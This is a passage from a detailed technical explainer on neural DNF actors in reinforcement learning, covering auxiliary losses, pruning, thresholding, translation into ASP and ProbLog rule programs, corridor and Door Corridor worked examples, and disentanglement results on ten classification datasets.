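$$L^{(1)} = \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_i \big|1-|f_i|\big|, \qquad L^{(2)} = \frac{1}{N_W}\sum_i \big|w_i\,(6-|w_i|)\big|, \qquad L^{(3)} = \frac{1}{N_C}\sum_j \big|1-|c_j|\big|.$$

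If there is an encoder, the predicate loss L⁽¹⁾ pushes its N_F outputs f_i towards 1 or −1 so that they can serve as true-or-false atoms. An output of 0.2 adds 0.8 to the sum, and an output of 1 or −1 adds nothing.

L⁽³⁾, the AND-output loss, does the same for the outputs c_j of the N_C AND nodes. The translation later replaces their tanh with a hard switch between −1 and 1, which does less harm if the outputs are already close to those values.

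L⁽²⁾ is the weight loss, and the w_i are the N_W weights of the OR layer. Baugh and colleagues describe it as encouraging weights of 6 and −6, but the loss is zero at 0 as well as at those two values. The penalty on a single weight is largest at 3 and −3, where it equals 9. Weights smaller than 3 in size therefore shrink towards 0, and larger ones move towards 6 or −6. Because weights are usually small at the start of training, a strong weight loss at that stage would tend to shrink most of the OR layer's weights to 0.

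It would also interfere with a stochastic policy. Suppose every OR weight is 6, −6 or 0, every AND output is 1 or −1, and each OR node has at least one non-zero weight. Each raw output is then −6, 6, 18 or a higher number in steps of 12, so with two actions, either both are equally likely or one has a probability above 0.9999. A policy that goes left with a probability of 0.581 needs a gap of about 0.33 between the raw outputs, so its OR weights can't be restricted to 6, −6 and 0.

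### Which auxiliary losses were switched on

The coefficients that Baugh and colleagues list are very small, and several are zero:

| Loss | Corridors | Blackjack | Door Corridor | Taxi (imitation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate, λ₁ | no encoder | no encoder | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | no encoder |
| Weight, λ₂ | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 10⁻⁴ |
| AND-output, λ₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Agreement, λ₄ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |

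The AND-output loss appears to have played no part in training any of the PPO actors. The weight loss was active in only one PPO task, blackjack, where it added at most 0.000009 to the total loss as long as the weights stayed between −6 and 6. For comparison, the agreement loss adds 0.0065 for raw outputs of 5 and 3, and 0.0007 for 1 and −1.

This doesn't fit well with what Baugh and colleagues say about Door Corridor. They write that the predicate, AND-output and agreement losses help the actor to make exactly one action true, but also make training less likely to reach a good solution. Yet they list the coefficient of the AND-output loss as zero, and the predicate loss can't have added more than 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is negligible beside the other terms unless the exponent is a misprint. If the list is right, both the benefit and the harm must come from the agreement loss or from something outside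 the auxiliary losses, such as the rising δ. They give no results for training without the agreement loss, so its effect is inferred from the mathematics above, not measured.

The agreement loss may also slightly counteract the entropy bonus. With two actions, the lowest value the loss can take at any given probabilities is twice the entropy (0.73 is twice 0.365), and this minimum falls as the policy becomes more deterministic. If the training code lets the gradient pass through the probabilities as well as the tanh values, the loss discourages randomness with a weight of up to 0.002. The entropy bonus encourages randomness with a weight of 0.1, at least 50 times as large, so an agreement coefficient of 0.001 is unlikely to force a policy to be deterministic when the task requires a mixture of actions.

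### Why the critic can stay a black box

The critic in this design is the kind of network that the actor is meant to replace. This hardly makes the policy less readable, because the agent needs the critic only during training and the actor's rules are the whole policy.

The critic influences which rules the actor learns. If it overestimates the value of some state, PPO may train the agent to go there too often. But that mistake shows up in the actor's rules, where a reader can find it. The critic's weights would help explain how the mistake came about, which matters more for repairing the training process than for checking the finished policy.

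A readable critic would also be harder to build from the same parts, because it has to estimate quantities such as "nine more steps on average", and a network of ANDs and ORs is designed for true-or-false conclusions. A critic that doesn't have to be readable can use whatever size and structure predict returns best. Baugh and colleagues count this as an advantage over Differentiable Logic Machines, an earlier rule-learning system that is also trained with PPO but needs a specially designed critic.

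This argument has two limits. First, the actor and critic share the encoder in Door Corridor, so the critic's errors can affect the atoms that appear in the actor's rules. Second, the rules alone don't show how much a choice matters. The corridor program sends the agent left in cell 1, but it doesn't show how many extra steps going right would take. The critic or a simulation of the alternative can give a rough idea of that.

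## Translating the trained network into a logic program

When training ends, the actor's weights are still arbitrary real numbers. Baugh and colleagues turn them into rules by pruning connections, thresholding the weights, pruning again and writing out the program. If the actor has an encoder in front of it, they first round the encoder's outputs to 1 or −1. The details differ between policies that are close to deterministic, which can become ASP programs, and policies that have to keep their probabilities, which become ProbLog programs.

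| | ASP program | ProbLog program |
|---|---|---|
| Test for removing a connection | The agent's path stays the same | No action probability moves by more than 0.001 |
| Layers that thresholding changes | AND and OR | AND only |
| Output of the OR layer afterwards | True or false for each action | A probability for each action |
| Form of the action rules | Ordinary rules | Annotated disjunctions |

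### Pruning

The pruning algorithm removes one connection, recomputes the policy, and restores the connection if the policy fails the test in the table. It repeats passes over the network until a full pass removes nothing, and deletes any node left without connections. For stochastic policies, it compares the new probabilities with those the actor learned in training, not with those from the previous removal. Otherwise, ten removals that each moved a probability by 0.0009 could together move it by 0.009.

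Each pass covers the connections from AND nodes to OR nodes first, then those from inputs to AND nodes. This order probably saves work, because once an AND node has lost all its outgoing connections, its incoming ones no longer matter. In the blackjack actor, each of the 64 AND nodes has 44 incoming connections and two outgoing ones, one per action, for totals of 2,816 and 128.

To see which connections can go, it helps to rewrite the output of an AND node. Suppose that every input is 1 or −1 and that δ has reached 1. An atom that has the truth value its weight calls for adds the size of that weight to the sum, and a violated one subtracts it. If S is the total size of the weights and V is the total size of those whose atoms are violated, the weighted sum is S − 2V. The bias is M − S, where M is the size of the largest weight, so

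$$\text{raw output} = M - 2V.$$

Removing any weight except the largest leaves the node's raw output unchanged when that weight's atom is satisfied, and raises it by twice the weight's absolute value when the atom is violated. The removal is harmless if the node is clearly false whenever the atom is violated.

For example, in the four-cell corridor, an AND node with weights (−4, 4, 0, 0) means "not in cell 0, and in cell 1". Its raw output is 4 in cell 1, −12 in cell 0 and −4 in cell 2. Removing the weight on cell 0 raises the output in cell 0 to −4 and leaves the others unchanged. The node is still false in cell 0 because being in cell 1 already rules out being in cell 0.

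The path test for deterministic policies checks only the states the agent passes through, so it is weaker than it may sound. Baugh and colleagues also trained an actor on a corridor of 11 cells, numbered 0 to 10, with the start in cell 7, the goal in cell 3, and switched controls in cells 5 to 8. The program they extracted has one AND node, `conj_3`, which is true when the agent is not in cell 5, 6 or 7. The agent chooses left if `conj_3` is true and right otherwise.

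The agent therefore chooses "right" in cells 7, 6 and 5, where "right" moves it left, and then chooses "left" in cell 4. This is the shortest route, but the program leaves out cell 8, whose controls are also switched. An agent starting there would choose "left" and land in cell 9, then choose "left" again and return to cell 8, repeating this loop forever. The actor may never have learned about cell 8, or it may have learned the exception and lost it in pruning, since removing it doesn't alter the path from cell 7. Either way, the program is reliable only on the route the test covers.

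### Thresholding

Thresholding replaces every weight in a layer by −6, 0 or 6. Given a threshold τ,

$$w' = \begin{cases} 6 & \text{if } w \ge \tau,\\ -6 & \text{if } w \le -\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If τ is 0, weights that are already 0 stay 0. The step also replaces the node's tanh with a switch that outputs 1 if the raw output is above 0 and −1 otherwise.

Suppose an AND node has weights of 3.1, −2.4 and 0.3. The choice of τ decides which rule it becomes:

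| Threshold | New weights | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | (6, −6, 6) | `c :- a_1, not a_2, a_3.` |
| above 0.3, up to 2.4 | (6, −6, 0) | `c :- a_1, not a_2.` |
| above 2.4, up to 3.1 | (6, 0, 0) | `c :- a_1.` |

By the formula M − 2V, if only atom 3 is violated, the original node has a raw output of 3.1 − 0.6 = 2.5 and is still true. If atom 2 is violated, the output is at most 3.1 − 4.8 = −1.7, and if atom 1 is violated, it is at most −3.1. The node is therefore true exactly when atom 1 holds and atom 2 doesn't. A threshold of 1 would preserve this behaviour, but a threshold of 0.2 or 2.5 would not.

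The outcome changes only when τ crosses the size of some weight, so a program can try just one value per distinct weight. The chosen value is supposed to pass the same test as in pruning. This step can still change the policy, because the same threshold applies to every node in the layer and some nodes match no single rule at any threshold, as Baugh and colleagues showed in their later work on disentangling.

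For an ASP program, a single τ applies to both layers, and every action is either true or false. This works only if the actor marks exactly one action as true, which the agreement loss encourages.

For a ProbLog program, the OR layer keeps its trained weights, because weights of 6, −6 and 0 can't express most action probabilities. The AND layer still goes through thresholding, so its outputs are exactly 1 or −1. This matters for the ProbLog rules because the OR layer can then receive only a finite number of different inputs.

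Thresholding can make more connections redundant, so the pruning algorithm runs again before any rules are written.

### Why a thresholded node and its rule agree

An AND node whose weights are each −6, 0 or 6 becomes one rule. An atom with a weight of 6 appears unchanged in the rule's body, an atom with a weight of −6 appears with `not` before it, and an atom with a weight of 0 is left out. Each atom or negated atom in the body is called a literal.

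The observation becomes a set of facts. An input of 1 for an atom `a` adds `a` to the program. An input of −1 adds nothing, so `not a` holds by negation as failure.

Let the rule have n literals, with n at least 1, and suppose the observation violates k of them. Each satisfied literal contributes 6 to the weighted sum and each violated one contributes −6. The bias is 6 − 6n, so

$$\text{raw output} = 6(n-k) - 6k + 6 - 6n = 6(1-2k).$$

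If k is 0, the raw output is 6, so the node is true. The body of the rule also holds, so its head is true. If k is 1 or more, the raw output is −6 or lower, so the node is false. At least one literal in the body fails, so the rule doesn't make its head true. The node and the rule therefore agree on every possible observation, including those the agent never meets.

In their appendix, Baugh and colleagues divide the second case into three: only atoms that should be true are violated, only atoms that should be false are, or both kinds are. They prove the result for AND nodes and leave the similar proof for OR nodes to the reader. Here an OR node has m literals, each of which is an AND node's output or its negation. If s of them are satisfied, the weighted sum is 6s − 6(m − s) and the bias is 6m − 6, which gives

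$$\text{raw output} = 6(2s-1).$$

This is −6 if no literal is satisfied and at least 6 otherwise, so the OR node can become m rules with the same head and one literal each.

Both calculations need inputs of exactly 1 or −1, so thresholding replaces tanh with a step function. In practice, this changes the values very little. The tanh of −6 is about −0.99998771, and an OR node with positive weights would give a wrong answer only if these small differences from −1 added up over more than 80,000 false AND nodes.

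The proof guarantees that the program produces the same outputs as the thresholded network, including its mistakes. If the network marks two actions as true for some observation, so does the program, and if the network marks none, the program selects no action for the agent.

### Writing the ASP program

The finished network shown earlier for the four-cell corridor, which has a single AND node, translates into

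```
conj_0 :- in_s_1.
action(left) :- conj_0.
action(right) :- not conj_0.
```

Replacing `conj_0` with its one-atom body gives the two-rule program shown at the beginning. In cell 0, for example, the only fact is `in_s_0`, so `not in_s_1` holds and the agent goes right.

The same shortcut would make the 11-cell program longer. Its `conj_3` has three literals, and `not conj_3` is true if any of them fails. Without the name `conj_3`, the program would therefore need three separate rules for "right". Keeping AND nodes as named intermediate conclusions can thus make a program shorter.

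In all of these programs, facts lead to AND conclusions, which lead to actions, with no loops. An ASP program without loops has exactly one answer set, the set of atoms that the solver accepts as true.

### Writing the ProbLog program

In the stochastic case, the AND nodes become rules in the same way, but an OR node cannot be read as true or false. Its trained weights combine all the AND outputs into a raw score, and the softmax turns the scores of all the actions into probabilities. One can still list the resulting probabilities for each combination of AND outputs.

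With two AND nodes there are four combinations: both true, both false, or either one true alone. Each becomes the body of one annotated disjunction. The head contains the probabilities that the OR layer and softmax produce when the AND outputs have those values. For instance, the rule for the case where only node 1 is true has the body

```
conj_1, \+ conj_2
```

Each rule body includes every AND node, either plain or negated, so exactly one body holds for a given observation. ProbLog makes a separate random choice for each annotated disjunction whose body holds, so if two bodies held at once, the agent could draw "left" from one and "right" from the other.

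If C AND nodes remain after pruning, there are 2^C combinations of true and false, most of which never occur. To shorten the list, Baugh and colleagues merge AND nodes that have the same rule, then run every possible input through the AND layer and record which patterns appear. A node that is always true or always false can usually be left out of the rule bodies. They then compute the probabilities for the recorded patterns only.

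One blackjack program has 37 AND rules, which allow about 137 billion patterns, but only 201 annotated disjunctions. The number of patterns that occur can't exceed the number of distinct observations, and blackjack has just a few hundred combinations of hand, dealer's card and ace. The number of disjunctions also varies between training runs, and another blackjack actor gave a program with 58. In the larger program, each of the 201 bodies still has to include all 37 AND nodes. The first disjunction applies when all of them are false, and it gives "stick" a probability of 0.873.

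When the possible inputs cannot all be listed, one option is to write out all 2^C patterns, which covers every case but is impractical for 37 nodes. The other is to record only the patterns that occur during play. This keeps the program short, but an unfamiliar observation may produce a pattern that has no rule, so the program has no action to take.

The ProbLog program takes its probabilities directly from the network, so the two match closely. Baugh and colleagues report agreement to three decimal places. As with the ASP program, the comparison is with the network after thresholding and the second round of pruning.

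### From rules back to weights

The translation for ASP also works in reverse. Each rule becomes an AND node, with a weight of 6 for every plain atom in its body, −6 for every negated one and 0 for every atom that doesn't appear. The bias follows from the weights. If several rules have the same head, an OR node joins their AND nodes, with a weight of 6 on each.

Applying this translation to the two-lamp program produces the same network used earlier as an example of a neural DNF. The correctness proof uses the calculation above in reverse. The rule's head is true exactly when k is 0, which is also exactly when the node's raw output is positive.

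Baugh and colleagues require a rule's body to have at least one literal and not to contain the same atom both plainly and negated. A rule with an empty body, such as `action(left).`, means "always go left". The weights of its node would all be zero, so its raw output would be 0, which counts as false. An atom that appears both ways would need weights of 6 and −6 at once.

The reverse translation is useful because someone can edit a program and then run it as a network, which is much faster than calling a logic solver at every step. It covers only bivalent programs, and the reason is easy to see with two actions and two AND nodes. Let g be the gap between the raw outputs of the two actions. It is a constant plus a fixed amount for each AND output, with a plus sign if the node is true and a minus sign if it is false. Whatever the weights are, this means that

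$$g(\text{both true}) + g(\text{both false}) = g(\text{only 1 true}) + g(\text{only 2 true}).$$

Suppose a ProbLog program gives the first action a probability of 0.9 when the two nodes agree and 0.1 when they differ. A probability of 0.9 needs a gap of about 2.2 and 0.1 needs a gap of about −2.2, so the left side would be 4.4 and the right side −4.4. No OR layer on top of these two AND nodes can produce that policy. More AND nodes might be able to, but then translating the program would mean designing a new network instead of copying the rules one by one.

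Invented predicates are features that an encoder learns from raw observations. An editor can change how the rules use these features as long as the original encoder stays in place, but the reverse translation can't turn a new definition of a feature into encoder weights.

### The corridor with wall sensors

The corridor comes from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, where Sutton and Barto (2018) use it to show why an agent may need a stochastic policy. Their version is harder than the two described so far because the agent can't even sense walls. In *gym-short-corridor*, a coded version of the example, the agent receives the observation 0 in every cell. Baugh and colleagues added the cell numbers and wall sensors, and ended each episode after 50 steps if the agent had not reached the goal.

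With wall sensors, the agent only ever acts on two observations: a wall on the left in cell 0, and no wall in cells 1 and 2. (It would sense the right wall in cell 3, but the episode ends there.) The actor has four AND nodes and so 16 conceivable patterns, but two observations can produce at most two. The program that Baugh and colleagues extracted has one rule for each observation. The rule for cells 1 and 2 is the annotated disjunction shown earlier, with a probability of 0.581 for "left" and 0.419 for "right". The rule for cell 0 is

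```
0.041::action(left); 0.959::action(right) :-
    left_wall_present, \+ right_wall_present.
```

The condition `\+ right_wall_present` holds whenever the agent has to act, so one could delete it from both rules without changing the policy.

How good is this program? Let u be the probability of going right in cell 0 and p the probability of going right in cells 1 and 2. The expected numbers of steps still to go from the three cells are

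$$\begin{aligned}
E_0 &= 1 + uE_1 + (1-u)E_0,\\
E_1 &= 1 + pE_0 + (1-p)E_2,\\
E_2 &= 1 + (1-p)E_1.
\end{aligned}$$

(Going left in cell 0 only bumps the agent against the wall.) Solving for E₀ gives

$$E_0 = \frac{1}{u} + \frac{2 - p + p/u}{p(1-p)}.$$

Both terms containing u shrink as u grows, so u = 1 is best for every p, meaning the agent should always go right when it senses the left wall. The formula then reduces to the earlier one, 1 + 2/(p(1−p)), which is smallest at p = 1/2. The best policy without memory therefore goes left or right with equal probability wherever no wall is visible, and its expected return is −9.

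For the extracted program, u is 0.959 and p is 0.419:

$$E_0 \approx 1.043 + \frac{2.018}{0.2434} \approx 9.33.$$

Its expected return is about −9.33, a third of a step worse than the best possible and close to the average of −9.34 that Baugh and colleagues measured for their trained actors. Most of the loss comes from the uneven coin. The agent would need 9.13 steps on average with a fair coin and the same u, and 9.22 with the same coin and no bumps against the wall. The expected return changes very little around p = 1/2, so training only weakly corrects small errors in the coin.

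These figures ignore the 50-step limit, which has almost no effect on them. Under the best policy, an agent in cell 1 has a 1/4 chance of reaching the goal in the next two steps and a 3/4 chance of being back in cell 1. The first step takes the agent from cell 0 to cell 1, leaving time for 24 of these two-step rounds. The chance of failing in all of them is 0.75²⁴, or about one in a thousand, and cutting those episodes short changes the average by less than 0.01.

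In Sutton and Barto's own version, cell 0 looks like the other cells too, so u has to equal p. The formula simplifies to

$$E_0 = \frac{2(2-p)}{p(1-p)},$$

which is smallest at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. (The book sets this as an exercise.) The three versions show how much each kind of observation is worth:

| What the agent observes | Best policy without memory | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
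| Its cell number | Left in cell 1, right elsewhere | −3 |
| Walls on its left and right | Right at the left wall, otherwise a fair coin | −9 |
| Nothing | Right with a probability of 0.586 | −11.66 |

An even split is not always the right answer, even with wall sensors. Baugh and colleagues also trained an actor on a corridor of five cells, with the start in cell 0, the goal in cell 4 and switched controls in cell 1 only. Three cells now look alike, and "right" is the correct choice in two of them. If the agent always goes right at the wall, the expected number of steps is

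$$1 + (1+p)\left(\frac{1}{1-p} + \frac{2}{p^2}\right),$$

which is smallest at exactly p = 2/3, where it equals 13.5. The extracted program goes right with a probability of 0.674 when it senses no wall, so training came very close to the best value. At the left wall, however, it goes right with a probability of only 0.861, and the extra bumps bring the expected return down to about −14.24.

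## Why translation can change the policy's behaviour

The proof that a node and its rule agree assumes the weights are already −6, 0 or 6. But training produces weights like 3.1 and 0.3, and an atom with a large weight counts for more than an atom with a small one. Every atom in the body of a rule is equally necessary, so thresholding has to discard the sizes of the weights, and the translated policy can behave differently from the trained one.

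### Unequal weights

An AND node with weights (3, 1, 1) has a bias of 3 − 5 = −2, where 5 is the sum of the weights. On the input (1, −1, 1), where only atom 2 is false, the weighted sum is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, so the raw output is 3 − 2 = +1. The node counts as true even though one of its atoms is false.

Thresholding can turn this node into one of only two rules. A threshold of up to 1 keeps all three atoms, and a threshold above 1 but no higher than 3 keeps only atom 1.

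| Input | Raw output | Trained node | Rule with all three atoms | Rule with atom 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All atoms true | 3 | true | true | true |
| Only atom 2 false | 1 | true | false | true |
| Only atom 3 false | 1 | true | false | true |
| Atoms 2 and 3 false | −1 | false | false | true |
| Atom 1 false | −3 or lower | false | false | false |

The node represents "atom 1 and at least one of atoms 2 and 3", which neither rule matches. In their paper on disentangling, Baugh and colleagues call such a node entangled because no single rule can express it.

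Entangled nodes are possible because of how the bias works. The earlier derivation of the bias assumed equal weights. *Revisiting the Semi-symbolic Node from pix2rule* (2025), a blog post about an idea from 2022, applies the same two conditions to weights of any size. If atom j is the one that fails, they require

$$\beta = |w_j| - \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The right bias depends on which atom fails, so one bias can meet the conditions for every atom only if all the weights have the same size. With unequal weights, the designer has to choose the first term of the bias. The semi-symbolic node uses the size of the largest weight, M. As shown in the previous section, its raw output is then M − 2V, where V is the total size of the weights whose atoms fail. An atom whose weight is less than half of M in size can therefore fail on its own without making the node false.

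The stricter choice is the smallest non-zero weight, m. The raw output is then m − 2V, which is positive only if no atom fails. For the node (3, 1, 1), the bias becomes 1 − 5 = −4, and the raw output on (1, −1, 1) is −1, so the node is false. With this "min" bias, every AND node would match exactly one rule, and that rule could be recovered with a threshold of 0.

Baugh and colleagues nevertheless kept the largest weight in both of their 2025 papers. Mathematically, using the smallest seems likely to make training harder. Before pruning, nearly every weight is a little above or below 0. In blackjack, an AND node with 44 non-zero weights and a full-strength min bias would be true only if all 44 inputs had the right values, which is possible for at most one observation. The output also jumps when a weight reaches 0, whereas gradient training relies on small changes in weights having small effects.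 With weights (3, 1, 0.01) and all atoms true, the raw output is 0.01. If the last weight becomes exactly 0, it no longer counts as the smallest, and the raw output rises to 1.

Baugh and colleagues write that entangled nodes often appear even when a loss pushes the weights towards −6, 0 and 6 during training, which is another way to try to avoid them. In the policy networks, though, that loss covers only the OR layer, so it did nothing to make the AND weights equal.

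Thresholding can fail even when every node matches a single rule. Suppose one AND node has weights (0.5, 0.4) and another has weights (4, 1.5). In the first node, 0.4 is more than half of 0.5, so both atoms are necessary. In the second, 1.5 is less than half of 4, so only atom 1 matters. No shared threshold gives both rules, because it would have to be at most 0.4 to keep both atoms in the first and above 1.5 to drop atom 2 from the second.

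For classification, Baugh and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by trying a range of thresholds and keeping the one that scored best on validation data. They also retrained the network between pruning and thresholding, with the pruned weights fixed at 0. This retraining can repair damage from pruning but not from thresholding, which happens afterwards.

### The failed Door Corridor run

Baugh and colleagues trained 32 actors on Door Corridor. Of these, 26 learned to finish the task, and 25 of those gave working ASP programs. The researchers published the weights of the one whose translation failed, so readers can trace the error numerically.

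After pruning, the actor has four AND nodes with one atom each. A node with a single weight has no bias, so their outputs are

$$\begin{aligned}
c_0 &= \tanh(3.03\,x_7), & c_7 &= \tanh(0.56\,x_{13}),\\
c_9 &= \tanh(-1.56\,x_2), & c_{11} &= \tanh(-1.05\,x_9),
\end{aligned}$$

where the inputs x are true-or-false features from the encoder. Three OR nodes give the raw outputs for turning right, moving forward and toggling a door:

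$$\begin{aligned}
d_{\text{right}} &= 4.58\,c_0,\\
d_{\text{forward}} &= -3.48\,c_9,\\
d_{\text{toggle}} &= 1.29\,c_7 + 0.76\,c_9 + 4.33\,c_{11} + 2.05.
\end{aligned}$$

The 2.05 is the OR bias, which is the sum of the three weights minus the largest.

The failure occurs when features 7 and 9 are true and features 2 and 13 are false. The trained actor's raw output for "toggle" is then

$$1.29(-0.508) + 0.76(0.915) + 4.33(-0.782) + 2.05 \approx -1.29.$$

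Thresholding with τ = 0 replaces the three weights by 6, which makes the bias 12, and it replaces the AND outputs by exactly 1 or −1:

$$6(-1) + 6(1) + 6(-1) + 12 = 6.$$

| Node | Trained actor | After thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 0.995 | 1 |
| c₇ | −0.508 | −1 |
| c₉ | 0.915 | 1 |
| c₁₁ | −0.782 | −1 |
| Turn right (raw output) | 4.56 | 6 |
| Move forward (raw output) | −3.19 | −6 |
| Toggle (raw output) | −1.29 | 6 |

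Before thresholding, only "turn right" is true. Afterwards, "toggle" is also true, so the program gives the agent two actions at once. Choosing the action with the higher raw output doesn't help, because the two outputs are equal.

All four AND nodes keep their truth values, so the error comes from the OR layer. With the trained OR weights and AND outputs of exactly 1 or −1, the raw output for "toggle" would be −2.81, which is still false. Thresholding causes the error by giving c₉, whose weight is 0.76, as much influence as c₁₁, whose weight is 4.33. For an OR node, the counterpart of M − 2V is 2S − M, where S is the total size of the weights whose conditions hold. The node is true only if S is more than half the largest weight, and here S is 0.76, far below half of 4.33.

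A threshold of 0.9 would remove this clash. It sets both the 0.56 in c₇ and the 0.76 in the "toggle" node to 0, so "toggle" depends only on c₁₁ and is false here. But it might create a clash elsewhere. If feature 13 were true and the other three features were unchanged, the trained network's raw output for "toggle" would be about 0.02, just enough to count as true, but the program with τ = 0.9 would make "toggle" false. The published weights have only two decimals, so the actual output could also be slightly below 0. Baugh and colleagues show the calculation only for τ = 0.

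They concluded that thresholding can't handle weights that depend on one another in this way, and left a better method to future work. They also traced a loss of return in blackjack to thresholding.

### Splitting one node into several rules

Later in 2025, Baugh and colleagues presented disentanglement, which replaces thresholding in the AND layer. It represents a node as several rules that together reproduce the node's truth values, rather than as the single closest rule.

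Their example is an AND node with weights (−6, −2, −2, 2, −6). Its raw output is 6 − 2V, where V is the total size of the failing atoms' weights, so the node is true when V is less than 3. Atoms 1 and 5 must therefore both be false. The other three atoms have weights of size 2, so one of them can fail (6 − 4 = 2) but two can't (6 − 8 = −2). The node is true on four of the 32 possible inputs.

Thresholding with τ at 2 or below gives one rule with five conditions:

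```
c :- not a_1, not a_2, not a_3, a_4, not a_5.
```

Baugh and colleagues write that this alters the node's behaviour slightly. The resulting rule gives the right answer on 29 of the 32 inputs, but it misses three of the four on which the node is true. A higher threshold leaves the rule `c :- not a_1, not a_5.`, which is true on all four of those inputs but also on four where the node is false.

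Disentanglement produces three rules with four conditions each:

```
c :- not a_1, not a_3, a_4, not a_5.
c :- not a_1, not a_2, not a_3, not a_5.
c :- not a_1, not a_2, a_4, not a_5.
```

Each rule leaves out one of the three atoms with small weights. In general, a rule may leave out a set E of atoms if

$$\sum_{j\in E} |w_j| < \frac{M}{2}.$$

An atom with at least half the largest weight can never be left out, so it appears in every rule.

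The test follows from the formula M − 2V. If all the remaining conditions in a rule hold, only atoms in E can fail. Then V is less than M/2 and the node is true, so the rule is never true when the node is false. Conversely, if the node is true for some input, the atoms that fail for that input have a total weight below M/2. As a set, they therefore pass the test, and the rule that leaves them out is true. Both steps require inputs of exactly 1 or −1.

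Many of the sets that pass the test produce redundant rules. The empty set always passes, and in the example it produces the five-condition rule above. That rule is redundant because whenever it is true, all three shorter rules are true too. The algorithm avoids redundant rules by keeping only sets that would fail the test if any other atom were added. It starts from single atoms with small weights and adds others one at a time until no more can be added.

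For the node (3, 1, 1), half the largest weight is 1.5. Either of the small weights can go but not both, which gives

```
c :- a_1, a_2.
c :- a_1, a_3.
```

If an AND node has a negative weight in an OR node, the rules have to describe when the AND is false. The method then looks for the smallest sets of failing atoms that are enough to make it false. In the five-atom example, atom 1 or atom 5 is enough alone, and any two of the other three are enough together. Writing `n` for "the node is false", this gives five rules:

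```
n :- a_1.
n :- a_5.
n :- a_2, a_3.
n :- a_2, not a_4.
n :- a_3, not a_4.
```

Baugh and colleagues prove that a node with a positive OR weight never needs more rules than the number of inputs that make it true, but this limit can be very high. Suppose a node has one weight of 6 and twenty weights of 0.29. Ten of the small weights add up to 2.9, which is below 3, but eleven add up to 3.19. Each rule therefore leaves out exactly ten of the twenty small atoms, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. The upper limit for this node is 616,666 rules.

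The algorithm's running time can also grow exponentially with the number of atoms in a node, and Baugh and colleagues stopped it after 180 seconds in their timing test. Pruning first is therefore important, because it removes many of the small weights that would otherwise increase the number of rules.

### Results on ten classification datasets

Baugh and colleagues compared disentanglement with thresholding on ten datasets, training 5 to 18 networks on each. Four datasets have a yes-or-no answer: an artificial logic puzzle (Monk), breast cancer, edible or poisonous mushrooms, and diabetes. Two, on car ratings and types of forest cover, have several classes. The last four are models of gene networks, where the task is to predict which genes will be active at the next step.

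The scores below are average F1, where 1 is perfect. In the two columns for translated networks, each score is the trained network's score minus the reported drop. The rule counts are for the disentangled programs, and the last column gives the number of branches in an ordinary decision tree trained on the same data.

| Dataset | Trained network | After thresholding | After disentanglement | Rules | Tree branches |
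|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.992 | 4.0 | 49 |
| Breast cancer | 0.718 | 0.668 | 0.715 | 5.0 | 18 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.971 | 3.8 | 18 |
| Diabetes | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.861 | 27.6 | 31,394 |
| Car rating | 0.963 | 0.841 | 0.936 | 25.7 | 109 |
| Forest cover | 0.859 | 0.823 | 0.816 | 38.9 | 868 |
| Flower genes | 1.000 | 0.915 | 0.993 | 26.7 | 582 |
| Budding yeast | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.993 | 48.4 | 1,521 |
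| Fission yeast | 1.000 | 0.859 | 0.987 | 21.8 | 393 |
| Mammalian cells | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 21.5 | 424 |

The average loss over the ten datasets falls from 0.106 with thresholding to 0.016 with disentanglement. The gain is largest on the mushroom data, where thresholding lowered the score by almost a third.

Two entries in the table are less certain than they appear. For breast cancer, the paper also lists a score of 0.765 for the extracted rules, which is higher than the network's score and doesn't fit a drop of 0.003. For forest cover, it lists a score of 0.823 for the rules, which matches the drop from thresholding. The breast cancer results come from only five runs and vary a lot, so the difference there is weak evidence about either method.

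Forest cover is the only dataset on which disentanglement did worse. Baugh and colleagues suggest that the task's complexity and the encoder that produces the atoms for this dataset both contributed. An encoder's outputs can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but the guarantee for a split node applies only when they are exactly 1 or −1.

Comparing the number of rules with the number of decision-tree branches is biased towards the rules. In the yes-or-no tasks, the rules describe only when the answer is yes, while a tree needs branches for both answers. For car ratings and forest cover, the count includes only the AND layer and leaves out the annotated disjunctions that give each class its probability. Even so, 28 rules against 31,394 branches on the diabetes data is a huge difference, and the tree's score of 0.871 is only 0.01 higher. A tree-learning method that looks for the smallest good tree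 came closer to the rule counts, averaging 3.4 branches on the mushroom data with a score of 0.893.

The paper gives no rule counts for the thresholded programs, so it is unclear how much longer the programs become when nodes split.

### The OR layer

Disentanglement does not change the OR layer, which must still be thresholded to produce a true-or-false program. Baugh and colleagues tried splitting the OR nodes too, but found that this worked worse.

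One of their examples shows why. An OR node has a weight of 3.43 on one AND node and 1.28 on another, so its bias is 1.28. When all five atoms are false, the AND nodes output −0.52 and 0.54. The OR node's raw output is

$$3.43(-0.52) + 1.28(0.54) + 1.28 \approx 0.17,$$

which is true. If the AND outputs were exactly −1 and 1, it would be

$$3.43(-1) + 1.28(1) + 1.28 = -0.87,$$

which is false. The truth values of the two AND nodes are the same in both cases. A method that assumes exact inputs would conclude that the second AND node has no influence on the OR, since 1.28 is less than half of 3.43, and would leave it out of the rules. Simple thresholding at 0 happens to keep it.

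The failed Door Corridor actor has the same difficulty. Each of its AND nodes has only one atom, so there is nothing to split. A separate threshold for the OR layer would still help, because any value above 1.29 and up to 3.48 makes "toggle" depend only on c₁₁, which removes the clash. But the doubtful observation, where feature 13 is also true, remains a problem. With exact AND outputs, the trained "toggle" node would have a raw output of −0.23 there instead of 0.02.

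For a ProbLog program, the OR layer keeps its weights, and the rules from a split AND node share one head, so the annotated disjunctions can refer to the node by a single name. The probabilities may still change, because disentanglement preserves whether a node is true but not the size of its output. Suppose an AND node has weights (3, 1.4), and its output has a weight of 1 for "left" and −1 for "right". If only atom 2 fails, the raw output is 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, the node outputs about 0.2, and the agent goes left with probability 0.60. Disentanglement correctly turns the node into `c :- a_1.`, since 1.4 is less than half of 3. The node then outputs exactly 1, which raises the probability of going left to 0.88.

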